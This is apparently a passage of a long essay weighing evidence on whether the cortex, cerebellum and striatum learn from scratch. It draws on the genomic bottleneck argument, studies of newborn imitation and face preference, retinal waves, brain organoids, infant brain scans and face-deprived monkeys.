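For the whole brain, Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Specifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, which is more than enough to specify the connections among its 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table of every possible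 connection would take at most 90,000 bits, multiplied by a small factor to include the strength of each connection.

So our genes cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. But a short rule can specify any number of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. The genome's small size therefore doesn't imply that the connections are random, or that the brain starts without knowledge.

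Lack of space in the genome is unlikely to explain the random wiring in flies either. Suppose each of the 2,000 Kenyon cells has seven inputs, each from one of 54 glomeruli. A complete list of these connections would take about 10 kilobytes, and a fruit fly's genome can hold tens of megabytes. The wiring is therefore probably random because random mixing works well, or at least well enough.

Zador uses the same arithmetic to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate, so the genome must contain compact rules for building the circuits behind it. He calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". But he thinks the bottleneck may also favour generic wiring rules, such as one for a basic circuit that visual and auditory cortex share. Byrnes would agree, and he could accept many of Zador's innate behaviours if the brainstem and hypothalamus control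 them.

A rule for building a grid contains no knowledge of the world, though. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, acknowledge that simple developmental rules don't usually give a network specialised abilities such as a spider's web-building. They wanted to find out whether a compact rule could do so.

### Networks that work before training

The method uses two artificial networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the small one represents the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of 0s and 1s, which stands for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. It does this for every pair that can connect, which sets all the weights in the large network.

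The researchers trained the two networks in turns. They started the large one with random weights and trained it on some images. They then trained the small network to reproduce the improved weights, and the large network started its next round of training from this imperfect copy. For the digits, they repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested the large network with only the weights that the small one had generated.

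| Task | Times smaller the "genome" was | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. The large digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while the small network behind the 94% score had 1,973. Shuvaev and colleagues had similar success with video games. In one game, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well from the first episodes as a fully trained one, even when the "genome" was about 3,500 times smaller than the network. The compression was much weaker for a simulated cheetah that had to learn to run. They report excellent initial performance with a genome 4.9 times smaller than the network, and a gradual decline as they compressed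 it further.

They also shuffled the weights of a digit network, keeping the same values but putting them in the wrong places. Its score dropped to 10%, so the knowledge must have been in the arrangement. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual. This fits Byrnes's view that innate settings can speed up learning without containing any of what the network learns.

The unshuffled networks did not learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition. They began with useful knowledge even though they were made of similar units that all followed the same rules, a combination Byrnes finds hard to imagine. A small genome therefore does not prove that the cortex starts without knowledge.

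It is less clear whether evolution could do the same for a cortex. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing the connections of the human cortex would take 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome holds, and their best compression was only a few thousandfold. But the genome would not need to store everything an adult knows. The labels also get longer only slowly as the network grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 34 are enough for 10 billion.

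A more serious difference is that Shuvaev and colleagues' method feeds what the large network has learned back into the "genome". Animals can't pass on what they learn in this way. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that this step is biologically unrealistic, but think that ordinary natural selection would have a similar effect more slowly.

Their method also relies on a distinct label for every neuron and on a rule that always produces the same connection from the same two labels. Random wiring breaks this rule. If chance decides which fibres a granule cell connects to, the small network has no information about what the cell will respond to, so it can't set suitable weights on the connections from that cell. The experiment is a good reply to the argument from the size of the genome, but it doesn't weaken the argument from random wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest adding random rules to their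 model, such as one in which each neuron connects to about 10% of its neighbours.

### When innate weights help

A young animal that can already do something useful is more likely to survive. Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the probability p of still being alive changes at each step according to

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))].

Here c is the proportion of an animal's responses that are correct, and α measures how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has about a 94% chance of surviving ten steps. An animal that has not yet improved and is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. After several dozen simulated generations, the animals with innate ability had replaced all those that began with none.

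Shuvaev and colleagues concede that the model doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. Byrnes would add that a newborn can get useful behaviour from its brainstem, so its cortex needn't be competent from the start.

Innate weights can also slow learning. A network with innate knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, seemingly because it had to unlearn the digits first. Starting with knowledge of photographs helped a network to read house numbers, but the benefit came from the layers nearest the image. Copying only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. If evolution has given the cortex any useful weights, they are therefore likely to be in the early sensory areas, because edges and textures are much the same in every generation.

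### The dispute over layer 4

Jan, who had asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex the idea of a slanted edge, was willing to concede the point about the cerebellum and the fly, which were outside his field. But he doubted that the neocortex separates patterns at random. He took Byrnes to mean that the connections from granule cells in layer 4 to pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, in layers 2 and 3 are effectively random at first. Those pyramidal cells would then have to learn what the signals from layer 4 mean.

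Jan objected that neighbouring cells in layer 4 carry similar information. The sensory and motor areas contain orderly maps, which are very similar even in species whose ancestors separated 64 million years ago. In the touch area, neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring patches of skin. If 100 neighbouring cells all respond to the left thumb, a pyramidal cell that connects to any four of them at random will still receive information about the left thumb. Evolution could therefore prepare the circuits above a patch based on its position.

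Byrnes can reply that such a map is part of the architecture, and that knowing a signal comes from the thumb is very different from recognising a key by touch. This is a reasonable defence of most of what he claims. But a fixed connection from the thumb's patch to the muscles of the hand might produce a useful movement without any learning, and a cortex that did this would not be learning from scratch. Local randomness doesn't rule out such a connection, because wiring that is random in single cells can be predictable across a large group of them. A fly's output neurons can respond alike in different flies for much the same reason.

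Jan also said that the connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 are not random. They go to particular parts of a pyramidal cell's dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. Synapses close together on a dendrite also tend to be active at the same time, in developing cells as well as mature ones. Jan realised that Byrnes could accept all this and say that the connections start out random and learning organises them. Even the order in developing cells could be learned, because learning may begin before birth. Jan's last objection was that cells in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles in animals that have never seen. Byrnes asked whether this would still be true without retinal waves.

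Some areas of the neocortex, including the motor cortex, lack a clear layer of granule cells, so the argument can't apply to them directly, though it might apply indirectly. If the visual cortex has to learn what its input means, its output will also mean something different in each animal, and the motor cortex and striatum will have to learn to interpret it. One random layer early in the pathway could therefore force many later regions to learn, but only for signals that pass through that layer. The striatum gets signals from the superior colliculus's innate detectors by another route, and could in principle respond to these without learning.

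The argument is strongest for the fly's mushroom body, where researchers have traced the connections. Byrnes says he isn't sure what experiments have found in vertebrates. For the cerebellum, random local wiring is still a plausible guess, since the genome couldn't list the inputs of 50 billion similar cells and the circuit would work well without such a list. For the neocortex, the argument would need evidence that the connections between layer 4 and layers 2 and 3 are random before activity shapes them, and Byrnes cites none.

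## Who controls a newborn's behaviour

Researchers can test the hypothesis by observing newborn animals, without tracing connections. If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does without learning must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* lists three questions about any useful behaviour in a newborn: whether the behaviour is real or someone misread the experiment, whether the baby learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. It notes that a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, which leaves plenty of time for learning.

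*Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023) discusses an experiment with three problems. Researchers laid newborns face down on a small skateboard, so that they could move their arms and legs, and played them recorded speech. Babies of French mothers moved more in response to French than to English, and the researchers concluded that newborns have cortical networks ready to recognise their native language. But the researchers did not find the effect in babies of English-speaking mothers, so it may not be real. If it is real, the babies could have learned the sound of French in the womb. The brainstem also responds differently to different speech sounds, so the cortex may have played no part in the effect.

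### Do newborns copy faces?

Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies two to three weeks old copy adults' gestures, including sticking out the tongue. Imitation would be harder to explain as learning, because a newborn has never seen its own tongue and couldn't have seen anyone else's before birth.

In their first experiment, an adult showed six babies four gestures: sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth, pushing out the lips and moving the fingers one after another. Student volunteers then watched videos of the babies without knowing what each baby had seen, and judged which gesture it was copying. The volunteers were most likely to pick a gesture when the baby had seen it.

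In the second experiment, twelve babies sucked on a dummy while the adult stuck out his tongue or opened his mouth. The dummy kept the adult from adjusting his performance to the baby's response. He then made his face blank, removed the dummy and waited 150 seconds. The babies made each movement more often after seeing it than after seeing the other one. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that newborns can represent a movement they see and a movement they feel in a common form.

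The researchers compared two gestures because a moving face might simply excite a baby and make its mouth more active. But one gesture could be more exciting than the other. Byrnes mentions the rival explanation that babies stick out their tongues at whatever interests them, including flashing lights and bursts of music.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues used many more comparisons in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016). They tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, though only 64 were awake and calm enough to include in the analysis across all four ages. The researchers presented each baby with eleven displays, including facial expressions, hand movements, sounds, a spoon poking out of a tube and a box opening. They checked whether babies made each of nine gestures more often in response to the matching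 display than to the ten others.

The babies stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at the hands, sounds or objects. But over the four ages together, they did so about as often at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Oostenbroek and her colleagues could also reproduce the original result at one week and at nine weeks, when the babies stuck out their tongues significantly more at a tongue than at an open mouth. This effect disappeared when the researchers used the happy face for comparison. In 14 of the 36 combinations of gesture and age, the babies made the matching gesture more often than they did for at least one other display, but they never made it significantly more often than for all ten others.

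Beating all ten is a demanding standard. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the comparisons were independent, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The comparisons share data, so the true figure would be higher, but a weak effect could still easily fail. For tongue protrusion, however, the three failed comparisons all involved silent moving faces, which looks more like a general response to faces than bad luck. Oostenbroek and her colleagues doubt this explanation too, because the babies responded less to faces that were making sounds.

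Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, reanalysed the same data and found that the babies did imitate tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that analysis "statistically liberal". *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most studies with negative results tested babies older than a week, while the vast majority of studies in the first week reported imitation. Earlier results were already mixed. According to *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, one review found no effect in 63% of the conditions tested, and even for tongue protrusion, 48% of experiments failed to find imitation.

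Newborns may respond specifically to a tongue, but there is little reason to think that they copy gestures in general. This matters for Byrnes's third question. Meltzoff and Moore rejected the idea that each gesture might set off a ready-made response, partly because the babies seemed to copy four different gestures. If newborns respond only to a tongue, one fixed circuit could explain it, and Byrnes could put that circuit in the brainstem. Blumberg and Adolph add that a cortical explanation needs signals to travel from visual cortex to motor cortex, over long connections that newborns don't yet have.

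### Why newborns look at faces

Newborns also prefer to look at faces, and the evidence for this is much better. They look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth than at other arrangements. *Face detection mechanisms* cites reports of this preference within minutes of birth, and of similar preferences in newly hatched chicks and tortoises. These animals had never seen a face, so they can't have learned the preference from faces.

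Newborns' preference for faces may be a preference for any pattern with more in the upper half than the lower. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes how newborns also prefer other patterns of this kind, such as an upside-down triangle. By three months they prefer only faces. A crude detector for such patterns would still be useful to a baby, since the top-heavy thing near it is usually somebody's face.

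*Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes two mechanisms that John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991. Conspec, which lies below the cortex, makes the newborn look towards anything with the rough layout of a face. Conlern, which is in the cortex, gradually learns to recognise faces from what Conspec makes the baby look at. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson in support of his own division, which is very similar. The innate detector only has to give the cortex many faces to learn from, not knowledge of what a face is.

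Newborns also prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, a preference they must have learned after birth. Some part of the brain therefore learns about faces very early, so the results of a test even a few days after birth may reflect both innate and learned preferences.

It is less certain that the innate detector lies below the cortex. *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues for a route through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, partly because a newborn's cortex is immature and shows only limited activity. But Aslin, Fox and colleagues, in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, point out that electrodes on the scalp pick up signals that match newborns' preference for faces. This suggests that the cortex receives information about faces, but it doesn't show that the cortex turns the baby's eyes. The evidence from chicks doesn't settle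 the matter either. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* describes a direct comparison of chicks and human newborns using the same images, which can show whether they have similar preferences. But a chick's preference could come from its pallium, the counterpart of our cortex.

Newborns who had lost interest in bars tilted at 45° looked longer again when shown bars tilted at 135°, so they could tell the angles apart. Some researchers took this to show that newborns see with their cortex, because they believed at the time that only visual cortex contained cells sensitive to angle. Blumberg and Adolph report that such cells also exist in the superior colliculus and even in the retina.

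### When the cortex begins to move the body

Blumberg and Adolph have a more general reason to doubt that the cortex controls what newborns do. In adults, electrical stimulation of the primary motor cortex moves the body. In rats, it produces no movement until about 25 days after birth, and then only simple movements such as straightening the wrist. By 30 days it can produce grasping, and the movements grow more complex until about 60 days. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% in adults.

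The fibres from the motor cortex reach the spinal cord long before this, within days of birth in rats. For the first weeks, though, a rat's motor cortex behaves like a sensory area. In 20-day-old rats, cells there fire after the limb has moved, in response to the feeling of the movement. By contrast, cells in the red nucleus, a part of the midbrain, fire before a one-week-old rat moves its forelimb, and stimulating them makes the limb move.

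Researchers can't put electrodes into the brains of healthy babies, but strokes provide some evidence about what controls their movements. In adults, a stroke in the motor areas of the cortex often causes immediate paralysis. Blumberg and Adolph say that similar strokes around birth cause no detectable movement problems at first, and that the disability usually appears at least six months later. This suggests that the damaged cortex wasn't contributing much to the newborn's movements. They conclude that the cortex begins to control movement in humans at three to six months.

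Aslin and his colleagues object that most of this evidence is from rodents, and that none of it directly shows that a newborn's cortex is disconnected from the control of its eyes. Eye control matters here because most experiments on infant minds measure where babies look. Aslin's group suggests that the cortex works alongside the lower system and gradually modifies it. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, similarly propose that the cortex's influence is weak at first and grows over the first year. They admit that their proposal goes well beyond the existing data, and say the same of Blumberg and Adolph's view.

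In their reply, *Infant action and cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph add evidence from macaques, whose motor cortex starts to produce movement at a similar stage of development as in rats and cats. They now estimate that this happens in humans at six months or later. But they found no experiments in any species that stimulated the young cortex to see whether the eyes moved, and they accept that the cortex could start to control the eyes before the limbs.

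Their two articles also disagree about an important piece of human evidence, the effect of magnetic pulses aimed at a newborn's motor cortex. The first says the pulses elicit movements, while the reply says they cause electrical activity in the arm muscles but no movement. Either way, signals from the cortex can reach the muscles at birth. It is still uncertain whether the cortex normally sends any that affect the newborn's behaviour.

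Byrnes welcomes Blumberg and Adolph's conclusion, but it supports him less than it seems to. While the motor cortex cannot yet move the body, a newborn would behave the same way whether the cortex had no innate skills or had skills whose connections were still maturing. Learning would explain why movements in rats gradually progress from simple to complex, but so would wiring that matures slowly.

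Late control also makes it harder to say how the cortex learns to move, since at first it can't try anything out. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that the random early outputs of the brain's learning parts might make an animal twitch. Young rats do twitch, hundreds of thousands of times a day while asleep, but according to Blumberg and Adolph the brainstem causes these twitches. In their account, each twitch sends back a sensation from the limb, and the motor cortex builds a map of these sensations before it takes any control. Byrnes can accept this, since a learner can discover a lot about a body that something else is moving, but the cortex would have to do its trial and error later.

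### Animals that walk on their first day

A foal can stand up and walk within hours of birth. It may have practised moving its legs in the womb, but it can't have practised holding up its weight. If the skill comes from its cortex or cerebellum, Byrnes has to explain how that region learned so much so quickly.

He can say that the foal walks with its brainstem and spinal cord. The spinal cord contains circuits that move the limbs alternately. Blumberg and Adolph report that the brainstem can support complex posture and walking in rats for at least the first three or four weeks of life, so a mammal can walk before its motor cortex can move its legs.

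However, a newborn foal's motor cortex may be more mature than a newborn rat's. Blumberg and Adolph rely on a comparison of 271 developmental events in 18 mammals, including brain growth, eye opening and the start of walking. The events happen in much the same order in every species, but some species are born later in the sequence than others. Macaques, for example, are born at a later stage than humans, cats and rats. A foal might be born so late that its cortex already controls some of its movements, and it would then also have had longer to learn in the womb.

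The cerebellum is another difficulty, because it normally helps an animal keep its balance, but Byrnes says that it too is useless until it learns. Silencing a newborn foal's motor cortex or cerebellum would be a better test than watching the foal walk. If the foal could no longer stay upright without its cerebellum, Byrnes would need to show that it had learned to balance before birth or in its first few attempts.

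### Living without a cortex

In a condition called hydranencephaly, a fetus loses nearly all of its cerebral hemispheres, usually because their blood supply fails. Fluid fills the space. *Hydranencephaly* gives a rate of about one in 5,000 continuing pregnancies. The midbrain, thalamus, cerebellum and basal ganglia usually survive.

In 2007, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker cited these children as evidence that a person can be conscious without a cortex. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account at length. An earlier medical report had assessed four such children in good conditions and found all of them conscious. Merker then joined an internet group for parents and carers of children with the condition, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families. He filmed the children, who were between ten months and five years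 old, for four hours and agreed with the report that they were awake and responsive to what happened around them.

Byrnes's argument needs the children only to have responded to their surroundings with so little cortex, whether or not they were conscious. Merker's evidence is informal and has an anatomical weakness. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that congenitally "decorticate" children still had some cortical tissue, including a remnant of the frontal lobe in one scan. The children Merker met had also had months or years to learn. As with the cats whose cortex researchers had removed, the striatum and cerebellum may have produced some of the behaviour he saw.

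Even a child with no cortex would show only that the rest of the brain is enough for certain behaviour. Healthy newborns might still use their cortex for it, just as most adults use the left hemisphere for language although some people manage with the right. The babies with strokes are better evidence, because they seemed to move normally at first without the damaged tissue. But they can't show that the tissue contained no knowledge, since it might have been storing skills that the baby would not use for months. To find out, researchers have to examine the young cortex itself.

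## Order in the cortex before experience

Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles before the animal has opened its eyes. Jan raised this as an objection to Byrnes. Young cortex shows other kinds of order too, including regular firing in brain tissue grown in a dish and distinct responses to cats and trees in two-month-old babies. Order alone doesn't contradict Byrnes, because the genes could have produced it as part of the architecture, or the cortex could have learned it from activity inside the body. He would be wrong about a piece of cortex only if, without any learning, its order helped the animal or stored knowledge that would help it later.

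### Edge detectors before the eyes open

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered these edge-sensitive cells, found them in 1963 in kittens that had never seen a pattern, although the cells responded more sluggishly than an adult cat's. In 1974 they reported that monkeys without visual experience also had the cells in their normal arrangement, in which the edge angle that each cell responds to most strongly changes in small, regular steps across the cortex.

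Ferrets can be studied at an earlier stage of visual development because their eyes stay closed for about a month after birth. Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker (1993) found ferret neurons that preferred particular angles about a week before the eyes opened. In other ferrets, they used a drug to stop neurons in the visual cortex from firing from the age of three weeks, and the preferences stayed as weak as they normally are at that age. So the neurons needed activity to become sharply tuned. The experiment began too late to show where the weak preferences came from.

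Chance could be enough to give a cell a weak preference for edges at a particular angle. Suppose a cell adds up the brightness of four neighbouring points, with random weights of 3 (top left), −1 (top right), 2 (bottom left) and −2 (bottom right). It receives 3 + 2 = 5 if only the left half of the patch is bright, 2 if only the top half is, 0 if only the bottom half is and −3 if only the right half is. This cell therefore responds best to a vertical edge, and a cell with almost any other set of random weights would also respond best to some angle.

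In the monkeys and ferrets, neighbouring cells prefer similar angles. Random weights alone wouldn't produce this pattern, but a smooth wiring plan might, because neighbouring cells receive many of the same inputs. The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets also developed a map of angles, so whatever makes the map is not specific to visual cortex.

An edge detector is also of no use until other cells can interpret its signals. Ho Ko and colleagues (2013) recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of young mice, then tested which of them were connected. The neurons were already selective when the eyes opened, but those with similar preferences were no more likely than others to be connected. They became more likely to connect later, as the mice began to see. At least in this local circuit, single cells were tuned before they formed the connections that would use their tuning.

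### Waves from the retina

Byrnes answered Jan by asking whether edge detectors would still form without retinal waves. These waves occur before the retina can respond to images, when a burst of firing starts in one place and spreads to neighbouring cells across part of the retina. The signals travel to the superior colliculus, and through the thalamus to the visual cortex. Points close together on the retina fire at nearly the same time and distant points usually don't, so a learner could use the waves to work out which of its inputs are neighbours. The front of a wave is also a bit like an edge, because it is a moving boundary between active and quiet cells.

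Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, trained a learning algorithm on simulated waves of spontaneous activity. It developed edge detectors similar to those that the same kind of algorithm develops from photographs. An animal could therefore learn about edges in the dark, though a simulation can't show that animals do.

Researchers have altered real waves to find out what they contribute. In mice, the waves of the first week or so after birth depend on acetylcholine, which acts on a receptor with a component called beta-2. Mice without the beta-2 gene have abnormal waves. Jianhua Cang and colleagues (2005) found that the fibres from the thalamus to the visual cortex were less precisely arranged in these mice, as was the adult cortex's map of the visual world. Disrupting the waves with a drug during the first week had the same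 effect, so the missing gene probably caused these defects by altering the waves.

But a circuit might need the waves only to keep its cells healthy. Michael Crair's laboratory at Yale tested this in 2011 by restoring beta-2 in the cells that send signals out of the retina. This changed the pattern of the waves but left the overall amount of activity about normal. The connections from the eyes to the brain still failed to sort properly, so the pattern matters, as we would expect if the waves are training data.

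These mouse experiments concern maps of visual space, but Michael Weliky and Lawrence Katz (1997) did a similar experiment on the preference of neurons in the visual cortex for particular angles. They used electrical pulses to make the fibres in a young ferret's optic nerve fire together. The neurons became less selective, but the layout of the map of angles stayed normal. Byrnes can attribute the loss of selectivity to bad training data. The layout apparently doesn't depend on that data, so he has to count it as architecture.

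Molecules called ephrins label positions along the developing visual pathway and guide incoming fibres to roughly the right place in the map of visual space. Cang and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked both these ephrins and the normal waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. The horizontal dimension of the map in the visual cortex had almost disappeared, but the vertical dimension was fairly normal and must have another source. Molecular labels and patterned activity together seem to explain nearly all of the horizontal map, and neither contains any knowledge of what objects look like.

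The waves may carry some information about the world. Crair's laboratory reported in 2021 that shortly before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to travel in the direction that images will move across its retina when it runs forward. Removing this bias impaired the superior colliculus's later response to movement. If waves like these also train the cortex, the case resembles Byrnes's imaginary bird, whose brainstem can recognize a good song. In both cases, the genes would supply information about the world to the source of the training signal rather than to the part that learns from it. But the finding fits Byrnes's view less well in another respect, because the superior colliculus, which seems to have learned from the waves, belongs to his Steering Subsystem.

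### Firing sequences in a dish

Brain organoids are small lumps of tissue grown from stem cells. They contain many of the cell types of a developing brain but receive no signals from eyes, ears or limbs. Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues looked for order in the firing of organoid neurons in *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, a preprint whose final version appeared in Nature Neuroscience in November 2025.

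The preprint by Van der Molen and colleagues describes recordings from eight human organoids, nine mouse organoids and six slices of cortex from young mice, made on chips with 26,400 recording sites, of which 1,024 can record at once. In all the tissue, many neurons fired together in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds, with quieter periods between them. The researchers called neurons that fired at least twice in every burst "backbone" neurons, though for the mouse slices they required this in only 70% of bursts. On average, 28% of the neurons in the human organoids were backbone neurons.

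Backbone neurons tended to reach their peak firing in the same order from burst to burst, and the researchers call this repeated order a sequence. The neurons that peaked early had the most consistent timing. When the researchers shuffled the recorded spikes while keeping each neuron's average rate and the size of the bursts the same, the order disappeared.

Van der Molen and colleagues also compared the organoids with eight cultures of mouse cortical neurons. Biologists make such cultures by separating the cells of the cortex and letting them reconnect in a flat layer, which destroys the tissue's original arrangement. These neurons also produced bursts, and some fired reliably in every burst, but they all peaked at about the same time. The researchers concluded that the sequences depend on an architecture that forms during development, not on experience. The preprint's abstract calls this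 architecture "innate", but the published abstract omits the word.

The organoids support the conclusion better than the slices do. The slice that the preprint presents in detail came from the touch area of a 13-day-old mouse, which had already felt a good deal with its whiskers, since mice begin to move them actively at 10 to 12 days of age. An organoid has no such experience, but its neurons may change their connections in response to their own firing, and the order did become more regular over months in the dish.

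The comparison with flat cultures shows that the tissue's three-dimensional arrangement matters. But a repeated sequence needn't represent anything. If neuron A excites B after 10 milliseconds and B excites C after another 10, every burst that starts with A will run in the order A, B, C. That order would be useful knowledge only if it corresponded to something the animal needs, such as the movements of swallowing. Nobody has found such a correspondence in an organoid. UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* nevertheless describes the finding as a sign that the brain has instructions for navigating the world.

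The preprint mentions two other lines of research that fit Byrnes's view better than this. Young rodents produce firing sequences in the hippocampus that resemble the ones they later produce while running along a track. The early sequences can't represent a track the animal has never seen, so the animal presumably learns to link them to places later, as in Buzsáki's dictionary of nonsense words. Other researchers have used an organoid connected to a computer to recognise speech. Their method, reservoir computing, leaves the network as it is and trains a separate program to interpret its activity, so the organoid was useful only after that program had been trained.

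### Two-month-olds in a scanner

Scanning babies while their eyes are open tests more directly whether the cortex has any content. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake babies at about two months and 65 at nine months (66 according to their methods section). After discarding scans with too much head movement, they analysed data from 101 babies at two months and 44 at nine months, and compared them with 17 adults.

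The babies lay looking up at pictures that doubled in size over three seconds, while nursery rhymes played through headphones. There were three pictures in each of 12 categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, fences, food, supermarket shelves, shopping carts, towels and trees. The researchers left out faces, because people probably have special mechanisms for them.

The scanner measures the change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity in each small block of tissue. Each picture therefore produces a pattern of stronger and weaker responses across a region. O'Doherty and colleagues calculated how similar the patterns were for every pair of the 36 pictures, always comparing scans from different babies. If a region separates animals from objects, for example, a cat's pattern should be more like a squirrel's than a towel's.

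They found this in the ventral visual cortex, the areas on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The last two rows allow for differences in the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness.

| Ventral visual cortex | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the adults' pattern of similarities | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |
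| Individual pictures are distinct | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Animals are distinct from objects | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large objects are distinct from small ones | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The rubber ducks grouped with the animals at every age. A neighbouring area on the side of the brain, which helps adults perceive shapes, showed no sign of the categories at two or nine months. O'Doherty and colleagues think this counts against the theory that vision develops one stage at a time, from simple features to complex ones.

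The signal at two months was very weak. Before the researchers adjusted the scale, the average similarity between two pictures' patterns in the ventral cortex was always between −0.0082 and 0.0078. They could detect structure only by averaging 14,108 pairs of scans. Averaging is reasonable with restless babies, and the result was the same for full-term babies alone and for those who moved least. But the average reflects what the babies had in common and is little evidence of how well any one of them could tell a cat from a tree.

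They also controlled for only four visual properties. Animals and household objects differ in others, such as the curve of their outlines and the texture of their surfaces. A cortex that had begun to respond to curves and textures could group the pictures in much the same way without any idea of an animal.

O'Doherty and colleagues then ran the same pictures through three versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising images. One had random weights, one had learned to classify labelled photographs, and one had learned from photographs without labels. The network trained with labels matched the babies' cortex better than the untrained one did at both ages. The network trained without labels did about as well, and some of its layers matched the babies' ventral cortex better than they matched the adults'.

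So by two months the cortex contains more than a convolutional layout with random weights would provide. The result shows that a system can learn such features from unlabeled images, but the babies may not have learned theirs, because evolution could have produced similar features.

Two-month-old babies have had plenty of time to learn. Byrnes estimates that babies have been awake for 4 million seconds by three months, which implies about 2.7 million by two months. That is about twice the number of photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training AlexNet. The comparison overstates the variety of what a baby has seen, since a baby in a cot sees nearly the same thing for long periods, but a network trained on ImageNet also goes through the same photographs many times.

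O'Doherty and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the categories come from rapid learning or a biological mechanism present at birth. They suspect experience isn't the whole explanation, since babies this young see blurred images and little colour. But blurred images still show overall shapes, and shape may be enough for learning many of the differences the scans found.

It is also unclear whether the categories were any use to the babies. Researchers can detect information in a brain region with a scanner even if no other part of the brain uses it yet. Infants do not distinguish animals from objects in where they look until about ten months, long after the difference appears in their cortex. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty questioned whether babies who can distinguish a cat know what a cat is.

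Premature babies could help separate learning from maturation. The researchers counted age from each baby's due date, so a baby born two months early had been seeing for about four months at the first scan. If visual experience produces the categories, premature babies should have clearer ones than full-term babies of the same corrected age, unless medical problems slow their development. The sample of 130 included 29 premature babies, and O'Doherty and colleagues plan to compare them with the full-term babies.

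### Raising monkeys without faces

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised macaques from birth without letting them see any faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review by some of the same researchers, the monkeys' carers wore masks that hid their faces but not their hands or bodies. Dividers kept the young monkeys from seeing other monkeys in the room, but they could still hear and smell the others.

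Brain scans of macaques raised for a year without seeing faces found none of the patches of cortex that respond especially to faces in normal macaques. The monkeys did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and a normal map of the visual field, so the damage was limited to the category they had missed. When they later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

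Arcaro and colleagues allow that experience may be necessary for the "formation (or maintenance)" of face patches, since an innate patch could have disappeared without use. But normal macaques don't have face patches at birth either. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of two normally raised monkeys, starting at the age of ten days, that showed the patches emerging. Together the two experiments are good evidence that the face patch is learned.

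In Arcaro and colleagues' experiment, normal monkeys preferred to look at faces even before they had face patches. Monkeys raised without faces showed no such preference, which suggests that it is learned too. However, *Face processing in animal models* cites experiments in which Japanese macaques raised for months without faces still preferred them. Byrnes would expect this second result, since an innate detector below the cortex would explain it and may also explain newborn babies' preference for faces. If the first result is right, such a detector is weaker in monkeys than he might hope, or stops working without practice.

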